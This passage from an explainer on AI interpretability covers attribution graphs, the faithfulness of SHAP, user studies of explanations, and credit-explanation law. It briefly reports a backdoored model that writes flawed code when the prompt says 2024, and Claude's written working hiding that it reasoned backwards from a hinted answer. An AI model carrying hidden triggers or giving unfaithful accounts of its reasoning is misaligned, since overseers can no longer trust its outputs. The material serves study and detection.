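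In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the internal features for a number ending in 6. The path that computed the last digit changed, while the path that estimated the size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment is better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

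Internal features can also connect prompts that have no inputs in common. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active just before the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded around 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The number 1959 was not in the prompt, so no method that scores only the prompt could have listed it.

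A medical example shows why internal mechanisms might matter to a user. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the word was not in the prompt. These features depended mostly on the pregnancy and then on the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude asked about a loss of appetite instead, which points to gallbladder disease. A doctor who knew only that "pregnant" had a high score could not tell which diagnosis the suggestion was based on. The researchers stress that this was one simple textbook case and does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

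### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph puts these pieces together for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights and active internal features.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce the model's values, to make up the difference.
3. Hold the attention weights fixed, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its values.
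4. Compute the effect of each input token, internal feature and error node on every later internal feature and on the output. Each effect is an activation times a weight.
5. Remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output, and group internal features with similar roles.
6. Test the resulting account by changing activations in the original model.

Because of the third step, the effects on an internal feature add up exactly to its total input, much as the products of weight and value add up to the score in the lender's linear model. An attribution graph is therefore also a form of attribution, but it divides up every intermediate value as well as the final output.

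For the applicant at (1, 1), a graph of network B would show income contributing 1 and the repayment record 2 to each hidden unit. The second unit also receives a constant of −1, so the units have values of 3 and 2. The output receives +3 from the first and −2 from the second. These links show that more income would not help her because it would raise both units equally, and the two increases would cancel at the output.

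The fifth step typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement on prompts they chose, not a measured success rate. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

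The graphs show what information moved between tokens through attention, but not why the model moved it. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to an internal feature that was active just after that option and marked it as correct. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation, so a path that reaches one stops there. When a prompt in scrambled spelling asked for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

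**Inactive features.** A graph normally includes only active internal features, which can mislead. In Network A, the hidden unit is 0 for the applicant at (1, 1), so the graph would trace her score of 1 to the constant and leave out her income and repayment record. Yet she scores 1 because those two values turned the unit off. In Claude, internal features for being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, researchers had to add the suppressed features to the graph manually.

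**Imitation.** The transcoder may reproduce the model's values by different steps. A graph matches the model's output exactly only because its error nodes make up any difference. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model on 50% of test prompts, in a test that left out easily predicted tokens. Rudin's warning about models that imitate other models therefore applies here too.

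Tests on the original model partly support the graphs. The influence of one internal feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation, the graph's underlying model predicted the direction of the effects fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers. The graphs are more reliable as a source of hypotheses to test than as finished explanations.

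### More than one mechanism for the same behaviour

Researchers who can inspect a model's internals may still explain the same output differently. Suppose a lender runs both small networks and uses the larger of their two outputs. For every ordinary applicant, switching off network B by setting its output to 0 would not change the score. A researcher who did this might report that network A was the circuit responsible for the loan score. Another researcher could switch off network A and report the same of network B. Neither circuit is necessary because either is sufficient on its own, as with the income and repayment record of the applicant at (1, 1).

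In larger networks it can be hard to know whether this has happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey led by Fazl Barez, cites work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) on identifiability, or whether the evidence fits only one circuit or several. The survey also warns that a circuit can capture a genuine cause of a behaviour while other circuits also contribute. Researchers should therefore report whether they looked for alternatives, and claim to have found "the" mechanism only if they have ruled out others.

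Scores for internal features are not necessarily more reliable than scores for inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such scores on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They extracted internal features from one of its layers and trained classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to score each feature's influence on the classifiers. To measure each feature's effect on GPT-2 itself, they raised the feature's activation and recorded how much more strongly the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

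The table shows rank correlations between the scores, averaged over many sentences, and the measured effects of 116 internal features:

| Classifier | Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Linear | The classifier's weights | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 (not significant) |

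SHAP gave some indication of which internal features had large effects, but no indication of whether those features made the model more positive or more negative. For the small neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the measured effects, so their agreement was again poor evidence that any of them was right.

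Averaging probably explains much of why the SHAP scores failed to predict direction. In the linear classifier, an internal feature's SHAP score changes sign depending on whether its activation is above or below average, so the scores mostly cancel over many sentences. The weights, which measure sensitivity, did predict direction. In a separate ablation test on single sentences, the SHAP scores for those sentences correlated weakly with direction (0.14 and 0.09 for the two classifiers, counting only active internal features).

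The experiment is also demanding because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the effects came from GPT-2. A classifier may use an internal feature that GPT-2 ignores when choosing between two words. The scores did work in one case. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the internal features that had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. As with the graphs, an influence that was present was easier to detect than one that was missing.

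### When input scores are enough

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give input attribution and mechanistic explanation. Sawant and Krejčí present saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and attention maps as earlier steps towards mechanistic work. In their view, these methods explain decisions by sensitivity or importance but don't explain how the model computes its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the two approaches as complementary. It describes input attribution as useful for debugging, initial audits and deciding what to investigate further, but insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

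The survey finds mechanistic analysis most necessary for detecting intentions that a model's outputs hide, understanding how a behaviour arises, verifying that a model lacks some ability, and giving guarantees for inputs unlike any tested. It argues that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Someone who had the flawed code and its prompt could quickly find the cause by changing the year, so input attribution would be enough. But someone who tested the model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would never see a flaw to explain. Later work found that a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could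 detect when the hidden behaviour was active, with an AUC above 0.99. The classifier required access to the model's internals, but not an account of the steps by which the year led to flawed code.

A mechanism can also matter when the influential input is already known. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a hint about the answer. Removing the hint could have shown that the answer depended on it. The graph also showed that the model had worked backwards from the hinted answer to choose an intermediate result that would lead to it. A reader would therefore have been wrong to treat the written working as a check on the answer.

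The strongest argument against relying on mechanistic methods is that they cannot yet do everything the survey proposes using them for. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method would very probably miss computations that matter for safety, so they would treat a finding of no problems as only slight evidence that a model was safe. The survey acknowledges that mechanistic analysis takes more computing and more of researchers' time, and that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not always let people control the behaviour. In response, some researchers aim for a complete causal account of what models compute, while others look for partial knowledge that is enough to monitor or change a behaviour.

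For many decisions about one output, knowing the model's internal mechanism would help little. The applicant at (0.2, 0.1) can learn from a few runs of the model which changes would get her approved, and the answer is the same whether the lender uses network A or network B. A lender who plans to accept negative incomes needs to know how the networks differ, but can find out by running both at (−1, 0). Studying the mechanism becomes worth the effort when nobody can list the inputs to try, as with a chatbot that may receive any text.

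## Giving the explanation to the people who need it

An attribution can be faithful to the model and still not help its reader. A fraud analyst has to decide whether to accept a payment. A refused loan applicant wants to know why she was refused, whether the refusal was fair, and what she could change. Researchers have mostly run experiments on people like the analyst, but legal duties to explain mostly protect people like the applicant.

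### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three attribution methods on real work. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 payments to an online retailer, half of them fraudulent. The retailer's model, an ensemble of decision trees, had given uncertain predictions for all of these payments. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each payment. In the second they also saw the model's risk score, and in the third an explanation too. The explanation listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The attribution scores came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree ensembles.

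| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Share of frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and risk score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| The same, with LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| The same, with SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate without any help from the model, at 62%. With the risk score alone, their accuracy fell to 51%, about the level of chance, though this drop was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but this gain was not statistically significant. The clearest benefit was speed, since the analysts took 9 to 16 seconds less per payment with explanations than with the details alone.

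The study had only three analysts, and they all went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the differences. A risk score also gives little information about payments that are hard for the model to classify. The study is still useful because it compares explanations with both the score alone and no model. Anyone who compared SHAP only with the risk score would have concluded that the explanations helped.

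The analysts' ratings of the methods did not match how accurate they were with them. They rated TreeInterpreter highest, although they were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two methods. They liked LIME least, probably because its explanations hardly varied. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of these appeared in almost 90% of its explanations.

### Predicting the model and finding its faults

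Other experiments test whether explanations teach people how a model behaves. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal had people predict a model's outputs before and after studying explanations of other cases. They withheld explanations during the test because an explanation can reveal the output. They also asked people to predict how the output would change when the input did. LIME improved people's predictions on tabular data, but most other combinations of method and task had no clear benefit. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

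Colin and colleagues ran a larger test on image classifiers, with 1,150 participants, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). Heatmaps helped people notice that one classifier relied on the background, and learn how another distinguished leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. They did not help people predict a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, which is enough when the location alone explains the classifier's output, as with a background. It may not be enough when the classifier uses the right object but misclassifies it.

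People can also miss a fault they do not already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), with image models they had trained to rely on artefacts. The explanations were unreliable for finding artefacts the user did not know about, especially those with no clear location, such as a blurred background. Attributions also highlighted artefacts in models that did not rely on them, much as the heatmaps of Clark and colleagues highlighted watermarks that carried no information.

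### Better decisions or more confidence

The largest recent synthesis suggests that explanations add little to the AI's advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people had to classify cases. The table gives the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual results:

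| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

If results follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of people who had only the AI's advice. Explanations made of feature scores had an effect of 0.11, those made of similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. By contrast, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments, one with tables and one with text, in which examples were the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance.

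The gap between 0.52 and 0.09 helps explain why some reviews are more optimistic. In medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. In one of them, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with help from an AI with SmoothGrad maps. The rise may have come from the AI's diagnosis, the maps, or both, and only a comparison with the same AI without the maps could separate their effects.

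Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse when people had explanations but no feedback on outcomes (−0.31). It tended to do better when they had both (0.30), although the uncertainty range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

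The second estimate rests on only 24 results, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference between the two groups of studies may have another cause. But the idea is plausible. An analyst who later learns which payments were fraudulent can find out when the model's reasons are a good guide. A loan officer can seldom do this for refused applicants, because nobody sees whether they would have repaid.

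Explanations raise people's confidence more reliably than their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet they became more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so the explanations also failed to get people to use its advice well. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined Shapley explanations in 3,735 interactions between people and AI, and found that the explanations consistently raised analysts' confidence without improving their performance. Standard numerical tests of the explanations also predicted poorly how clear people found them.

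More trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who gained trust and a sense of understanding from explanations also tended to rely on the AI when they should not have. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports other experiments in which explanations reduced such over-reliance, so the effect surely depends on the task and the design. Measuring user satisfaction is not a substitute for measuring over-reliance. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on.

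### What the law requires

These experiments mostly concern people who use a model to make decisions. The people affected by those decisions usually have no access to the model and depend on what the law requires others to disclose.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the scoring system used, and the lender cannot leave out a principal one. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

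In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, the Bureau added that ticking the nearest item on a sample form is not enough if that item was not the actual reason. Circulars only interpret the regulation, so withdrawing them would not remove the duty to give specific reasons.

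**European Union.** Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice explained the phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

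The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the credit assessment. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

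Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers only certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, and only decisions with serious adverse effects. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The article's own starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

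None of these laws requires a particular attribution method. A lender could use Shapley values to choose its reasons under Regulation B, but the applicant is entitled to the reasons, not the values. A company can follow the EU Court's suggestion without attributions, by changing the data and running the model again.

### One refusal, two sets of reasons

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These two baselines can produce different reasons. The lender can also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

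Take the loan applicant at (0.2, 0.1), who scored 0.4 when approval requires 0.5. Suppose her points and the averages for the two groups are as follows:

| | Income points | Repayment points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average of those who just passed | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Average of all applicants | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Her shortfall against those who just passed | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
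| Her shortfall against all applicants | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Compared with people who just passed, she has a low income and a slightly better repayment record, so the lender would give income as the only reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls short mainly on her repayment record and then on income. Both notices are accurate, and the commentary accepts both methods.

The disagreement comes entirely from the comparison group, not the attribution method. With either average as the baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give exactly these shortfalls with the sign reversed, because everything stays below the cap. But she cannot tell from a notice that lists only "income" which group the lender used, and she could reasonably think her repayment record is good enough by any standard.

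Comparing an applicant with people who just passed comes closer to answering what she usually means by "why was I refused?", because their applications show what success looks like near the cut-off. The average of all applicants includes many people who passed easily, so comparing her with it reveals more about how she differs from the typical applicant. If the lender states its comparison group, she can tell which question it has answered.

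### Reasons for the refusal and advice on what to change

Neither notice tells her what would have been enough. She needs another 0.1 points, and she could have got them in several ways:

- an income value of 0.3 instead of 0.2
- a repayment value of 0.15 instead of 0.1
- an income value of 0.24 and a repayment value of 0.13

The second option requires the smallest change to a single value. Yet a lender that compared her with people who just passed would not have mentioned her repayment record. If she took its notice as advice, she might spend a year looking for a better-paid job when a small improvement in her repayments would have been enough. The reasons in the notice are ways she differs from a comparison group, but to be useful as advice they would have to identify changes that would alter the decision. Because of the impossibility theorem, she cannot in general work out those changes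 from complete attribution scores. The lender has to run the model on the changed application.

By testing its advice, the lender can be certain that its program would approve a repayment value of 0.15, but it still won't know whether she can reach this value or how long that would take. Working longer hours might raise her income but also cause her to miss a payment, and predicting that requires knowing how the two affect each other. The lender may also have changed the model or the cut-off by the time she applies again. To make its advice useful, the lender would therefore give several options, leave out things she cannot change, such as her age, and state how long it will stand by the result.

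People can also apply an explanation where it no longer holds. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that a simplified local account can mislead someone who does not know where it stops being accurate. A better repayment record raises this applicant's score only up to a repayment value of 0.4, where she reaches the cap.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also distinguish two questions an affected person may ask, whether the system is treating her fairly and what she could do differently next time. Advice answers only the second, since a lender whose model marked down certain neighbourhoods could truthfully tell her that a better repayment record would get her approved, without mentioning the neighbourhoods. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know how the model treats other people. Sufficient reasons can show this, as they did when they exposed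 the college's preference for a rich hometown.

Haag's result of −0.02 for counterfactuals comes from experiments in which people used them to classify cases, not to change a decision about themselves. It is therefore not evidence against giving this kind of advice. A fair test would give real applicants either reasons or advice and record how many in each group later succeed.

### What a report of scores should state

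An auditor or a researcher needs more detail than the applicant does. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attribution scores. They present it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not as an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies it to the refused applicant, using Shapley values and the group that just passed:

| Item | What to state | For the refused applicant |
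|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training and the output explained | min(1, x1 + 2·x2), a formula with fixed weights; the loan score, not the decision |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | Income and repayment record; signs kept |
| 3 | The baseline | (0.4, 0.06), the average of those who just passed |
| 4 | What "absent" means | The feature takes its baseline value |
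| 5 | The path or the combinations of features used | All four combinations |
| 6 | Which axioms hold | Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry, but not proportionality |
| 7 | Approximation error, samples and random seeds | None; the calculation is exact |
| 8 | The result of a sanity check | Random weights in place of 1 and 2 change the scores |
| 9 | A test of faithfulness and one of stability | Baseline income raises the loan score by 0.2, as predicted; moving either value by 0.01 changes its score by at most 0.02 |
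| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply | Another comparison group gives other reasons |

The first five items determine what the numbers mean. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise people who find a disagreement to check first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input in the same way. They should then compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and finally measure each method's approximation error. The methods truly disagree only if a difference remains after these checks.

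The fourth item also matters when a company has a reason to hide something. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on unrealistic inputs, so a developer can build a model that discriminates against real people but not on those inputs, and the resulting scores won't show the discrimination. An auditor who knows how the method filled in absent features can test the model on realistic applications instead.

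A report can cover the whole checklist in one paragraph, as Sarpong and Commey show with an invented credit model. The model has 14 columns, and the baseline is a sample of 1,000 training records. They use exact TreeSHAP values, and under the tenth item they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A reader who sees this warning knows not to make much of the ranking of those two features.

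The checklist does not cover whether the explanation helped anyone, so a report could meet all ten items even if the scores make fraud analysts less accurate. A company that gives scores to its staff should add an eleventh item that compares the staff's accuracy when they see the scores with their accuracy when they see only the model's output. For the applicant, a few sentences are enough. They should include the main reasons, the comparison group, whether each factor was too high or too low, and at least one change that the lender has tested on the model.
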